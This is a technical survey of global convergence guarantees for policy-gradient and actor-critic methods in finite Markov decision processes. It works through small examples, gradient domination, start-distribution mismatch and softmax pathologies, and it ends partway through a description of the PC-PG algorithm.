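# Global convergence guarantees for policy-gradient and actor-critic methods in finite Markov decision processes, and what they say about deep reinforcement learning

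## The problem, the algorithms and the meaning of global convergence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with making sequences of decisions when the only feedback is a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters step by step in the direction that increases expected reward. Actor-critic methods also learn an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic) and use it to update the policy (the actor).

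Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network, but the theory is most complete for a much smaller case, a finite MDP (finitely many states and actions) whose policy is a table with one parameter per state-action pair. Even there, following the gradient does not obviously lead to the best policy, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters. For about 20 years from 1999, researchers could usually prove only that the gradient goes to zero. Since 2019, they have proved for many policy-gradient methods that the policy's value approaches the best possible value.

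### A two-state example

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, use an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has a left state and a right state, and the actions L and R lead with certainty to the left and right states, respectively. The paper assigns each step a cost of 1 for staying left, 0 for staying right and 2 for moving. Subtracting each cost from 2 and halving the result gives rewards between 0 and 1, the usual convention, and leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward is then ½ for staying left, 1 for staying right and 0 for moving.

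A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 10 steps, and no policy can collect a discounted total above 10 if each reward is at most 1.

The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward. The values of the policy that flips a fair coin in both states satisfy V(left) = 0.25 + 0.45 × (V(left) + V(right)) and V(right) = 0.5 + 0.45 × (V(left) + V(right)), so V(left) = 3.625 and V(right) = 3.875. The optimal policy goes right and stays there, which gives a value of 9 from the left state and 10 from the right.

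The action-value Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the left state, staying has Q = 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.625 = 3.7625 and moving has Q = 0.9 × 3.875 = 3.4875. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s), which in the left state is +0.1375 for staying and −0.1375 for moving, and in the right state is +0.6125 and −0.6125.

In the left state, moving right is the optimal action, but its advantage is negative under the coin-flipping policy. This is because the advantage assumes that the current policy is followed after the action, and the coin-flipping policy would soon return to the left state. Moving right has a positive advantage only once the policy stays in the right state with probability above 19/27, about 0.70. A gradient method that starts from the coin flip therefore begins by lowering the probability of the optimal action in the left state,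 and corrects this later.

The discounted visitation distribution d(s) is the share of time spent in each state when step t has weight γ^t: d(s) = (1−γ) × Σ over t of γ^t × Pr(state at step t is s). Starting from the left, the coin flip gives d(left) = 0.1 × (1 + 4.5) = 0.55 and d(right) = 0.45. The value is 1/(1−γ) times the average reward under d, which is 10 × (0.55 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 3.625, as before.

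### The policy gradient and its factors

Write μ for the training start distribution, the distribution of first states used in the updates, and V(μ) for the value averaged over it. The policy gradient theorem, in the form proved by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, is

∇V(μ) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ over s of d(s) × Σ over a of Q(s,a) × ∇π(a|s),

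where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. (Sutton and colleagues do not normalise d, so their version lacks the first factor.) A change of policy also changes which states come up, and one would expect a term for that. There is none. To see why, differentiate V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) with the product rule. One part is the local effect of the new action probabilities in s. The other is the change in Q, which equals γ times the expected change in V at the next state. Applying the same step there, and again at the state after that, leaves only local effects, each with the weight γ^k times the probability of reaching that state after k steps. Those weights add up to d(s)/(1−γ). An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient from the states and actions it meets, with no model of the transitions.

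The policy that most of the theory treats is the tabular softmax policy. It has one free number θ(s,a), a logit, per state-action pair, and π(a|s) is exp θ(s,a) divided by the sum of the exponentials over all actions in s. Raising one logit raises that action's probability at the rate π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)) and lowers every other action b at the rate π(a|s)π(b|s). Put into the theorem, these rates turn Q into the advantage and give the formula that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, take as their starting point:

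∂V(μ)/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a).

When the coin-flip policy starts in the left state, the gradient component for staying in the right state is 10 × 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.6125, about 1.38. The component for moving right from the left state is 10 × 0.55 × 0.5 × (−0.1375), about −0.38.

The first factor is never zero, but each of the others can be zero or close to it. Multiplying the first factor by d(s) gives the expected discounted number of visits to a state, which here is 5.5 for one state and 4.5 for the other.

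The first problem is visitation. A policy that starts on the left and always plays L collects 5, where 9 is possible. Staying in the right state would have an advantage of 0.55 under this policy, but the policy never gets there, so d(right) = 0 and the gradient component for that state is zero. Moving right from the left state has a negative advantage because the policy would come straight back. Improving the policy requires changing its actions in both states at once, and the gradient does not reflect this.

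Low action probabilities can also make the gradient small, even when every state is visited. Suppose training starts in the two states equally often and the policy plays R with probability 0.001 in both. Its average value is about 4.74, against an optimum of 9.5, but no component of the gradient exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, and the component for staying in the right-hand state is about 0.0003. If the parameters are the probabilities themselves, the factor π(a|s) disappears and the component becomes 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × Q(s,a), but each update then needs a projection back onto valid probabilities.

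The advantage is the factor that should be zero, since no action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy. A single advantage can also be zero by coincidence, as it is in the left state when the policy stays in the right state with probability exactly 19/27. So a gradient near zero may mean that the policy is nearly optimal, that it rarely visits the states where its actions are suboptimal, or that it rarely takes the better action.

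### Why the objective is not concave

If a function is concave, any point where its gradient is zero is a maximum. Agarwal and colleagues show that expected reward is not concave, using a small MDP in which the agent makes two decisions in a row and receives a reward r only if both are right. If p and q are the probabilities of the right choices, the value is p × q × r, apart from a discount that is the same for every policy.

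If the right action has a logit of log 3 in both states and the other action has a logit of 0, then p = q = ¾ and the value is 9/16 of r. If the right action's logit is −log 3 instead, then p = q = ¼ and the value is 1/16 of r. Halfway between these two settings all logits are 0, p = q = ½, and the value is 4/16 of r. This is below the average of the two ends, 5/16 of r, so the value is not concave in the logits. It is not concave in the probabilities either, because ½ is also halfway between ¾ and ¼.

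The trouble comes partly from the product, since a good first decision is worth more when the second is good too, and partly from the softmax. In a bandit (an MDP with a single state) with two actions that pay 1 and 0, the expected reward is linear in the probability of the better action. But as a function of x, the better action's logit minus the other's, it is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is convex for negative x. At x = −7 its slope is below 0.001, although nearly all of the reward is still to be gained.

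### Stationary points, the usual guarantee until 2018

General optimisation theory provides only weak guarantees for functions of this kind. Under smoothness conditions and with suitable step sizes, gradient ascent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Early convergence results for policy gradients were similarly limited.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward received by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. He proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, but wrote that analytical results on where the updates eventually lead were not yet available. Theorists did understand one special case, a two-action rule, and it gave reason for caution. The rule settles, with probability 1, on always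 choosing the same action, and with some probability that action is the worse one, even though every expected step favours the better. Williams compared it to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers.

Sutton and colleagues proved convergence for a broad class of differentiable policies, with a critic of matching form fitted exactly after each update. Their abstract describes the limit as locally optimal, but the theorem establishes that the gradient tends to zero, which is also true at a saddle point. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999), Konda and Tsitsiklis studied average cost per step instead of discounted reward, with a critic that learns faster than the actor. They wrote that for gradient-based methods "one cannot expect to prove convergence to a globally optimal policy". For their better-behaved critic, they proved that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again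 and again, and converges to zero if the actor's parameters stay bounded. A softmax policy converging to a deterministic optimum violates that condition because its logits have to grow without limit.

Their pessimism was correct for general policy classes. Bhandari and Russo show this by requiring the policy in their two-state problem to play R with the same probability θ in both states. In the reward version above, the value from the left state is then 5 − 9.5θ + 13.5θ², which falls until θ is about 0.35 and then rises. Gradient ascent from any smaller θ converges to θ = 0, where the value is 5, although θ = 1 is also allowed and gives 9.

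Some work had treated the tabular case separately. *Actor-critic–type learning algorithms for Markov decision processes* (Konda and Borkar, 1999) analysed actor-critic variants meant to learn the optimal policy itself. The wider change of view came later. Bhandari and Russo point to a 2018 proof by Fazel and colleagues that policy gradient finds the global optimum in linear-quadratic control, a classical problem with continuous states and a non-convex objective. Agarwal and colleagues and, at the same time, Bhandari and Russo then proved corresponding results for finite MDPs. Both relied on the structure of decision problems, through an inequality (gradient domination) that bounds the distance from the optimal value by the size of the gradient.

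### Kinds of convergence claim

In these papers, "global convergence" means that the gap between the policy's value and the optimal value goes to zero. The parameters of a softmax policy typically grow without bound as this happens. Global convergence theorems still differ a good deal, as five results from the papers above illustrate. Natural policy gradient, in the last row, rescales the gradient before each update.

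| Result | Limit | Error after T updates | Policy covered | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues, fitted critic | stationary point | no rate | every late iterate | exact |
| Konda and Tsitsiklis, actor-critic | stationary point | no rate | infinitely many iterates | one simulated run |
| Agarwal and colleagues, projected gradient ascent | optimal value | order 1/√T | best of T iterates | exact |
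| Agarwal and colleagues, softmax gradient ascent | optimal value | no rate | every late iterate | exact |
| Agarwal and colleagues, natural policy gradient | optimal value | order 1/T | last iterate | exact |

A convergence result with no rate is asymptotic, meaning that it establishes convergence in the limit but doesn't bound the number of updates needed. A rate gives an iteration complexity, which is a number of updates sufficient to come within ε of the optimal value. This number is an upper bound that holds even for the worst MDP the theorem covers, so a typical problem may need far fewer updates. Only a lower bound, proved by exhibiting an MDP where the method is slow, can show that a bad constant is unavoidable.

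The best-iterate guarantee is weaker than it looks because one must still work out which of the T policies is best. Agarwal and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because the trajectories gathered to estimate a policy's gradient can also be used to estimate its value. With exact gradients, the last policy is often also the best. Cen and Chi (2023) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that projected gradient ascent with small enough steps never lowers the value under the training start distribution, so the last policy is the best one if the policies are judged under that same distribution. This is not guaranteed when the gradients are noisy.

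An exact gradient is computed from a known MDP. In the two-state example, this means solving two linear equations, and anyone who can write those equations down can also find the optimal policy directly by dynamic programming. Exact-gradient theorems, the only kind that Cen and Chi cover in their survey, are therefore about whether the optimisation landscape itself would stop the method from reaching an optimal policy. Learning from experience adds sampling error, which creates the danger Williams described, that chance results lead the policy to settle on an inferior action.

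Iteration counts also leave out the data needed for learning. The natural policy gradient bound does not depend on the number of states, but each update uses the exact advantage of every action in every state, and estimating those advantages takes data. Sample complexity, the number of observed transitions that suffice for a given accuracy, accounts for this data.

### Questions to ask of a guarantee

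1. For this kind of policy, does a small gradient imply a nearly optimal value, or only a stationary point?
2. Does the training start distribution give weight to every state that an optimal policy visits, and how much?
3. If the method is plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy, how small can the probability of an optimal action become during training?
4. How does the number of updates grow with the effective horizon and the number of states?
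5. Does the objective contain a penalty on nearly deterministic policies, and how far does the penalty move the optimum?
6. Does the update rescale the gradient, and what does the algorithm need to know to do so?
7. Is the gradient exact, and if not, how many transitions does each estimate take?
8. If a critic supplies the advantages, how accurate is it, and how fast does it learn compared with the actor?
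9. Do the sampled states carry the discount weights that the policy gradient theorem requires?
10. Is the policy a table, or a restricted class that may not contain an optimal policy?
11. Which of these conditions does the algorithm meet as someone has actually programmed it?

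## When a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy

In a finite MDP, every stationary point is optimal if the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves (the direct parameterisation) and the starting states used in training cover the state space. This is because the gap to the optimal value is at most a fixed multiple of the improvement estimated from the gradient, a property called gradient domination. It follows from a formula for the difference in value between two policies.

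### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford introduced the formula in 2002. For any policies π and π′ and any start state s₀,

V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ over s of d′(s) × Σ over a of π′(a|s) × A(s,a).

Here V and A are the value and advantage of π, and V′ and d′ are the value and discounted visitation distribution of π′. The gain from switching from π to π′ is the expected discounted sum of π's advantages along trajectories of π′.

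For the proof, suppose we follow π′ from s₀ and record r + γV(next state) − V(current state) at each step, where r is the reward. In the discounted sum of these records, the value of each state after s₀ is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀) remain. Their expected total is V′(s₀) − V(s₀). The expected record for a given state and action is Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a), so this total is also the expected sum of the advantages with weights γ^t, which is the right-hand side.

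In the two-state example, starting from the left, the optimal policy spends a discounted share of 0.1 of its time on the left and 0.9 on the right. Under the coin flip, its action has an advantage of −0.1375 on the left and +0.6125 on the right. The optimal policy's value exceeds the coin flip's by 9 − 3.625 = 5.375, which equals 10 × (0.1 × (−0.1375) + 0.9 × 0.6125).

### From the lemma to gradient domination

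Let d*(s) be the visitation distribution of an optimal policy π* that starts from the evaluation distribution ρ, and d(s) that of the current policy when it starts from the training distribution μ. With π* as the new policy, the lemma becomes

V*(ρ) − V(ρ) = 1/(1−γ) × Σ over s of d*(s) × Σ over a of π*(a|s) × A(s,a).

A learning algorithm knows neither π* nor d*. Agarwal and colleagues eliminate them as follows.

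In each state, the average of A(s,a) under π\* is at most the largest advantage, max A(s,a). Replacing the average with this maximum raises the right-hand side from 5.375 to 5.65 for the coin flip.

To replace d\* with d, we multiply and divide each state's term by d(s), then take the largest ratio d\*(s)/d(s) outside the sum. A policy's advantages average to zero under the policy itself, so max A(s,a) is never negative and this step gives an upper bound. The ratio measures the mismatch between where an optimal policy goes and where the current one goes. If training starts in each state half the time, the coin-flip policy has d = 0.5 in both. The largest ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, the remaining sum is 3.75, and the bound is 6.75.

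The remaining sum, 1/(1−γ) × Σ d(s) × max A(s,a), is the largest improvement predicted from the gradient for a move from π to any other policy π̄. We call it the first-order gain. Under the direct parameterisation, the gradient component for π(a|s) is 1/(1−γ) × d(s) × Q(s,a), and the predicted change is the sum of (π̄(a|s) − π(a|s)) times each component. Replacing Q with A does not change this prediction, because the differences π̄ − π add up to zero in each state. The prediction is largest when π̄ always takes the action with the highest advantage, and it then equals the remaining sum.

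**Replace d by μ.** The ratio d*(s)/d(s) still depends on the current policy. Since the first state alone contributes (1−γ)μ(s) to d(s), the ratio is at most D/(1−γ), where D is the mismatch coefficient, the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s). The result is

V*(ρ) − V(ρ) ≤ D/(1−γ) × first-order gain.

In the example D is 1.8, so the bound is 18 × 3.75 = 67.5, which is useless as an estimate because no value exceeds 10. The inequality matters because its constant is the same for every policy, so the gap goes to zero whenever the first-order gain does.

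The first-order gain can be zero even when the gradient is not. At an optimal policy, the gradient's components are proportional to Q and are usually far from zero, but no shift of probability between actions increases the value. That is what "stationary" means when the parameters must remain valid probabilities. The inequality also allows training from μ and evaluation from any other ρ, as long as D is finite, which requires μ to cover every state the optimal policy visits.

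### Why the landscape is benign

Bhandari and Russo explain the same fact through policy iteration, a classical dynamic programming method. Policy iteration computes Q for the current policy π and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest Q. The switch solves a one-period problem, which is to choose π̄ so as to maximise

B(π̄) = Σ over s of d(s) × Σ over a of π̄(a|s) × Q(s,a),

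the average value of following π̄ for one step and π from then on. By the policy gradient theorem, the gradient of the long-run value at π is 1/(1−γ) times the gradient of B at π̄ = π. A policy that is stationary for the long-run problem is therefore stationary for its own one-period problem too.

When the policy is a table of probabilities, B is linear in π̄, and a linear function on a convex set has no suboptimal stationary points. The long-run objective is not concave, but its stationary points are also stationary points of B, so a stationary policy takes only highest-Q actions in every state it visits. If it visits every state, policy iteration cannot improve it, so it is optimal.

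The general theorem has three conditions besides a start distribution that covers the states an optimal policy visits:

- The objectives are differentiable in the policy's parameters.
- The policy class is closed under policy improvement. For each policy in the class, the class also contains one that takes a highest-Q action in every state.
- The one-period problem has no suboptimal stationary points.

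Every stationary point is then globally optimal. If the one-period problem satisfies gradient domination, so does the long-run problem, with an extra factor of κ/(1−γ). The coefficient κ is at most D when ρ and μ are the same, and is sometimes much smaller.

A full table is closed because it contains every policy, but some small classes are closed too. Bhandari and Russo give the example of a seller who receives random offers and must decide when to accept one. If the current policy accepts offers above some threshold, the policy-iteration step produces another threshold policy, whose threshold is the expected value of waiting.

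A policy class can contain an optimal policy and still have a bad local maximum, as the two-state problem with a single probability θ of playing R shows. At θ = 0, staying has the higher Q in both states (5 against 4.05 on the left, 5.05 against 4.5 on the right). The policy-iteration step would therefore play L on the left and R on the right, which no single θ can do. Better coverage does not help. With half of the starts in each state, the derivative of the value at θ = 0 is −8.75, so θ = 0 is still a local maximum, with a value of 4.75 against an optimum of 9.5.

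### What survives when the conditions are relaxed

Suppose the class is only approximately closed, so that its best one-period improvement falls short of the best unrestricted one by at most ε. Bhandari and Russo prove that the value of every stationary point is then within κε/(1−γ)² of optimal. (They multiply values by 1−γ, so their bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ).) The actual loss can be close to this bound. At θ = 0, with equal starts, the shortfall is only 0.0275, because the policy spends only 5% of its time in the right state, where it errs. The proof needs the shortfall only at the stationary policy, so with κ at most 1.9 it allows a loss of about 5.2, and the actual loss is 4.75. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) extends the connection by showing that, under a regularity condition on the policy class, closure up to an error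 implies gradient domination up to a similar error.

Closure is sufficient but not necessary for ruling out bad stationary points. If θ must lie between ½ and 1, the value in the two-state problem rises to the optimum at θ = 1, so there is no bad stationary point. The class is not closed, however, because the policy-iteration step from the coin flip (θ = ½) still chooses L in the left state.

Problems with a fixed number of steps require weaker conditions. If each time step has its own parameters, the policy class only has to contain an optimal policy, and the one-period problem only has to be well behaved when the optimal values follow it. The proof works backwards from the last step, where a policy with zero gradient must act optimally. The step before it therefore faces the correct future values, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. However, training must be able to begin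 at any stage, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

The inequality is also specific to ordinary MDPs. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities can be anything in a given set, and a policy's value is its worst case over that set. Researchers had tried to prove a version of gradient domination for robust MDPs, but *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives counterexamples and shows that projected subgradient descent, the natural analogue of projected gradient ascent, can fail.

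### Projected gradient ascent and its rate

Projected gradient ascent adds η times the gradient to the table of probabilities, then moves each state's row to the nearest valid distribution. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with η = (1−γ)³/(2γ|A|), the best of the first T policies is within ε of optimal, for any ρ, whenever

T > 64γ × |S| × |A| × D² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²).

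The proof combines gradient domination with smoothness, which limits how fast the gradient can change. The gradient changes by at most β = 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³ per unit change in the policy, and the step size is 1/β.

1. Let g be the move that the policy actually makes, after projection, divided by η. Because the gradient cannot change much over so short a step, each update raises V(μ) by at least ‖g‖²/(2β).
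2. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so T updates cannot raise V(μ) by more than 1/(1−γ) in total. At least one of them must have ‖g‖² no larger than 2β/((1−γ)T).
3. After such an update, no permitted direction of unit length has a slope above 2‖g‖. Two policies are never more than 2√|S| apart, so the first-order gain is at most 4√|S| × ‖g‖.
4. Gradient domination multiplies this by D/(1−γ). Requiring the result to be at most ε and solving for T gives the bound.

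Three of the six powers of 1/(1−γ) come from smoothness, one from the range of possible values, and two from gradient domination, whose constant is squared. The theorem covers only the best policy found because the proof only guarantees that at least one of the T updates is short, which need not be the last.

This argument ignores how quickly the value must rise when the gap is large, since gradient domination then forces g to be large as well. If the gap after an update is δ, that update gained at least a constant times δ². So 1/δ grows by roughly a constant per update, and the gap falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T. Xiao proved this in 2022, and *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the theorem, which holds at every iterate. According to Cen and Chi, it reduces the number of updates to order |S| × |A| × D²/((1−γ)⁵ε).

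Only the proof requires the tiny step size. As the step size grows, projection puts all the probability on the highest-Q action and the method turns into policy iteration, which always converges. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* that the method converges at every constant step size and reaches an optimal policy after finitely many updates. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) adds that the optimality gap shrinks geometrically until then.

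In the two-state example with equal starts, the theorem's step size is 0.00028, and the first update from the coin-flip policy changes no probability by more than 0.001. With a step size of 0.73, the policy stays put in both states after one update and plays R in both after two, which is optimal.

Without discounting, the smoothness constant above is infinite. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) recovers a convergence rate by working within a set of policies on which a substitute for 1/(1−γ) stays finite.

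### Why the argument fails for softmax policies

Most implementations use a softmax instead of projection, which adds a factor of π(a|s) to the derivative for each logit. The first-order gain is the sum, over states, of the largest value of d(s)A(s,a)/(1−γ) across actions, without that factor. A small softmax gradient limits only the products of these values with π(a|s), so the gain can still be large if the policy hardly ever takes the better action.

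For the policy that plays R with probability 0.001 in both states, the softmax derivative for staying on the right was about 0.0003, while the first-order gain is about 0.29. The gradient domination bound therefore correctly allows a large gap. If the probability of R falls to one in a million, the first-order gain stays near 0.28 but the derivative drops to about 0.0000003, so no constant multiple of the softmax gradient can bound the gap for all such policies.

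This does not create a bad stationary point at any finite setting of the logits. Bhandari and Russo note that if one logit per state is held fixed, every small change in the probabilities corresponds to some change in the remaining logits. A suboptimal policy can therefore always be improved by a small change in the logits, and its gradient is never exactly zero. But in non-degenerate problems an optimal policy requires infinite logits, so the objective has no stationary points to which a theorem about their quality could apply.

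The logits could drift towards infinity as the policy approaches a suboptimal deterministic one, with the gradient fading along the way. Ruling this out requires studying the path that gradient ascent takes. For softmax policies, an inequality that bounds suboptimality by the size of the gradient must include the probability of an optimal action, and a convergence rate needs a lower bound on that probability throughout training.

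## Choosing the distribution of starting states

Gradient domination gives a useful bound only if the mismatch coefficient D, the largest ratio d\*(s)/μ(s), is finite and preferably small. The convergence theorem of Agarwal and colleagues for softmax gradient ascent is stricter and requires μ(s) to be positive in every state (full support). The user can often choose μ by deciding where simulated episodes begin.

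### The coefficient in a five-room corridor

Suppose five rooms stand in a row. In each of the first four, the agent steps forward or back, and stepping back from room 1 leaves it there. Room 5 is the goal, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. Policies are evaluated from room 1, with discount factor γ = 0.9.

The optimal policy always steps forward. Its discounted visitation shares are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 in the first four rooms and 0.6561 at the goal. If training starts in each room equally often, μ is 0.2 everywhere and the largest ratio of visitation share to μ is 0.6561/0.2, so D is about 3.3. If training always starts in room 1, μ is zero at the goal and D is infinite.

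Learning can still succeed when D is infinite, because D is a worst case over all current policies. The proof of gradient domination uses a sharper ratio, d\*(s)/d(s), which the table gives at the goal for policies that step forward with a fixed probability.

| Probability of stepping forward | Ratio, all starts in room 1 | Ratio, uniform starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 2.3 |
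| 0.1 | 947 | 3.0 |
| 0 | infinite | 3.3 |

A coin-flipping policy reaches the goal from room 1 often enough to keep the ratio small. The ratio becomes large for policies that mostly step back. A uniform start prevents this because a fifth of the episodes then begin at the goal, whatever the policy does.

If nine episodes in ten start in room 1 and the tenth starts in a random room, the goal has a weight of 0.02 and D rises to 33. For projected gradient ascent, the bound on the number of updates contains D squared, so it is 100 times as large as with uniform starts. The smallest possible value of D is 1, which requires μ to equal d\*, but constructing that distribution requires already knowing where an optimal policy goes.

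### A chain on which the gradient vanishes

Five rooms are too few to show how bad a single starting state can be. Agarwal and colleagues constructed a longer chain with states 0 to H+1. State 0 leads to state 1. In states 1 to H the agent has four actions. One moves it forward one state, and the other three move it back one state. Once the agent reaches state H+1, it stays there forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. All other states give no reward. The discount factor is H/(H+1), which gives an effective horizon of H+1 steps, and every episode starts in state 0.

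They consider every policy that gives each action a positive probability but the forward action less than ¼ in each state. These policies are ordinary, because with four actions at least one has a probability of ¼ or less, and whoever designs the MDP can make that one the forward action.

For such policies the value gap is at least (H+1)/8 − (H+1)²/3^H, and the norm of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). The same bound holds for derivatives of every order up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1. This range includes the gradient only when H is at least about 560, and second derivatives only when H is at least about 900.

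For H = 600, the gradient's norm is at most (1/3)^150, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷². The guaranteed gap is 75, but the true gap is close to the optimal value of 221 because these policies earn almost no reward. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so adding 3 × 10⁻⁷² to a probability of 0.24 doesn't change it. Gradient ascent would therefore make no progress, even with exact gradients.

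The base of 3 comes from a biased random walk. A walker who steps forward with probability ¼ and back with probability ¾ reaches state H+1 before returning to state 0 with probability 2/(3^(H+1) − 1), which is about 10⁻²⁸⁶ for H = 600. The walker reaches the reward so rarely that the gradient with respect to any forward probability can't be large.

Methods that escape saddle points by using curvature don't help either, since on longer chains the second derivatives are just as small.

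The same chain is much easier with uniform starts. D is then about 221, because the optimal policy spends 0.37 of its discounted time in the last state and μ gives that state 1/602. More importantly, some episodes begin next to the reward. For a policy with forward probabilities just under ¼, the derivative for stepping forward from state H is above 1. Once the policy has learned that step, the state before H gets a strong signal too, and learning spreads back towards the start.

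### Why other learners do better on the chain

The chain is hard for methods that look for a policy with a small gradient, because the initial policy already has one and they would stop there. It isn't hard for R-max, a classical exploration algorithm that assumes any action it hasn't tried often enough gives the highest possible reward, and plans a route to such actions. The chain has 2,400 state-action pairs in states 1 to 600, and no route from state 0 is longer than 601 steps. If the learner is told that moves are deterministic, it needs to try each pair only once, so about 1.4 million steps are enough.

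R-max keeps a record of what it has not yet tried, but the policy gradient contains no such information. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) compares how many samples different methods need when every episode begins in the same state. R-max and similar algorithms need a number polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the effective horizon and 1/ε. Standard policy-gradient methods can need a number exponential in the horizon, and so can Q-learning (which learns action-values directly) if it explores only by taking an occasional random action.

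### Whether every state needs a positive weight

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether softmax gradient ascent can fail when μ(s) is zero somewhere. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that it can, using an MDP in which every action leads back to the same state, so each state is a separate bandit. If training never starts in one of these states, no policy ever visits it, the gradient for its logits is zero, and its action probabilities keep their initial values. In the other states, the policy converges to the best actions, and the limit attracts gradient ascent from any nearby policy.

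In this counterexample, the final policy is optimal for the training distribution μ, because the neglected state contributes nothing to V(μ). It is suboptimal only if the evaluation distribution ρ gives weight to a state that training could not reach. So a guarantee that covers every state requires μ to have full support, but the example doesn't show gradient ascent failing on its own objective.

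Mei and colleagues left open the case of unichain MDPs, in which every policy eventually stays within a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. If we read this strongly, to mean that every policy reaches every state from μ, then μ does not need full support. For each state s, some deterministic policy minimizes the discounted time spent there, because finding that minimum is itself an MDP with a reward of −1 for each visit to s. By assumption that policy reaches s, so the minimum is positive. Let m be the smallest of these minima over all states. Then d\*(s)/d(s) never exceeds 1/m, and the gap to the optimal value is at most 1/m times the first-order gain. The inequality that Mei and colleagues prove for softmax policies contains the same ratio, so the bound applies there too.

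The constant can be very large, however. Suppose that in the corridor each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. Every policy now reaches the goal from room 1, but one that always tries to step back reaches it so rarely that 1/m is about 1,440. On a 600-state chain with the same slips, 1/m is on the order of 9^600. Slips like these provide enough coverage for convergence in the limit, but not for a useful bound on the rate.

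The usual definition of unichain is weaker. It allows states that a policy passes through briefly or never visits, so m can be zero, and then the argument fails. Researchers still treat the general problem as unsolved. In *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026) bound the mismatch by requiring μ(s) > 0 in every state. They warn that dropping this requirement may lead to local solutions, and they list weaker exploration assumptions as future work.

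### Local optima and how softmax policies leave them

Kumar and colleagues cite two papers on tree search for that warning. Kumar, Agrawal, Levy and colleagues introduced the method in a short 2024 paper, and *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) developed the theory. The papers use tree search to escape policies that are stationary only because their actions look best in the few states they visit.

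Always playing L is such a policy in the two-state example if every episode starts on the left. Its value is 5, while moving right once and then returning to the policy gives only 4.05. Tree search replaces the action-value with the value of the best plan over the next m actions, after which the agent returns to the current policy. With three actions, moving right and staying there twice gives 4.99, just below 5. With a fourth action, the agent can stay a third time and get 5.39, so the update starts to favour moving right.

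Koren and colleagues prove that a deeper search shrinks the set of bad stationary points, and they demonstrate escapes from such points on small MDPs called the Ladder and the Tightrope. The search needs a model or simulator, and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the depth m unless the search merges repeated states. A shallow search wouldn't help on the 600-state chain, where a policy that mostly steps back stays hundreds of steps from any reward.

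These local optima occur under the direct parameterisation, and softmax policies behave differently near them. Suppose the policy plays R with probability 0.1 in both states, and every episode still starts on the left. Under projected gradient ascent with small steps, the probability of moving right falls to exactly 0 before the probability of staying on the right has risen by 0.01. The policy then never visits the right state again, and its value stays at 5 instead of rising to 9.

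A softmax probability can't reach 0. After t updates, the probability of moving right is roughly proportional to 1/t, and so is the weight of the updates in the right-hand state. But the sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so those updates eventually add up to a large change. Once the policy is likely enough to stay on the right, moving there becomes advantageous, and gradient ascent converges to the optimum.

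This rescue is of no practical use. Solving the equations for very small steps shows that the probability of moving right falls to about 9 × 10⁻⁸ before it rises. If both probabilities start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, it falls to about 10⁻⁸³, and a learner that relies on samples would in practice never see the right state again. This one example doesn't settle the general case, but it shows that a theorem guaranteeing convergence in the limit could hold without full support and still be useless to a practitioner.

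### Restarts and learned start distributions

The simplest remedy is to start episodes from varied states. This is easy with a simulator that can be set to any state, and with uniform starts D is at most the number of states. That bound is weak in a large MDP, where many states may also be irrelevant or impossible in normal operation. Starting from states recorded while a competent person or program performs the task brings μ closer to d\*, if the recordings include the states that an optimal policy visits. With a physical robot or a live service, it may be impossible to choose the starting state, because every episode begins in the system's current state.

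PC-PG (Policy Cover-Policy Gradient) builds its own start distribution from a single initial state. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It keeps every policy learned so far. Together, the states and actions that these policies visit form the policy cover.
2. It adds a bonus to the reward for state-action pairs that the cover rarely visits.
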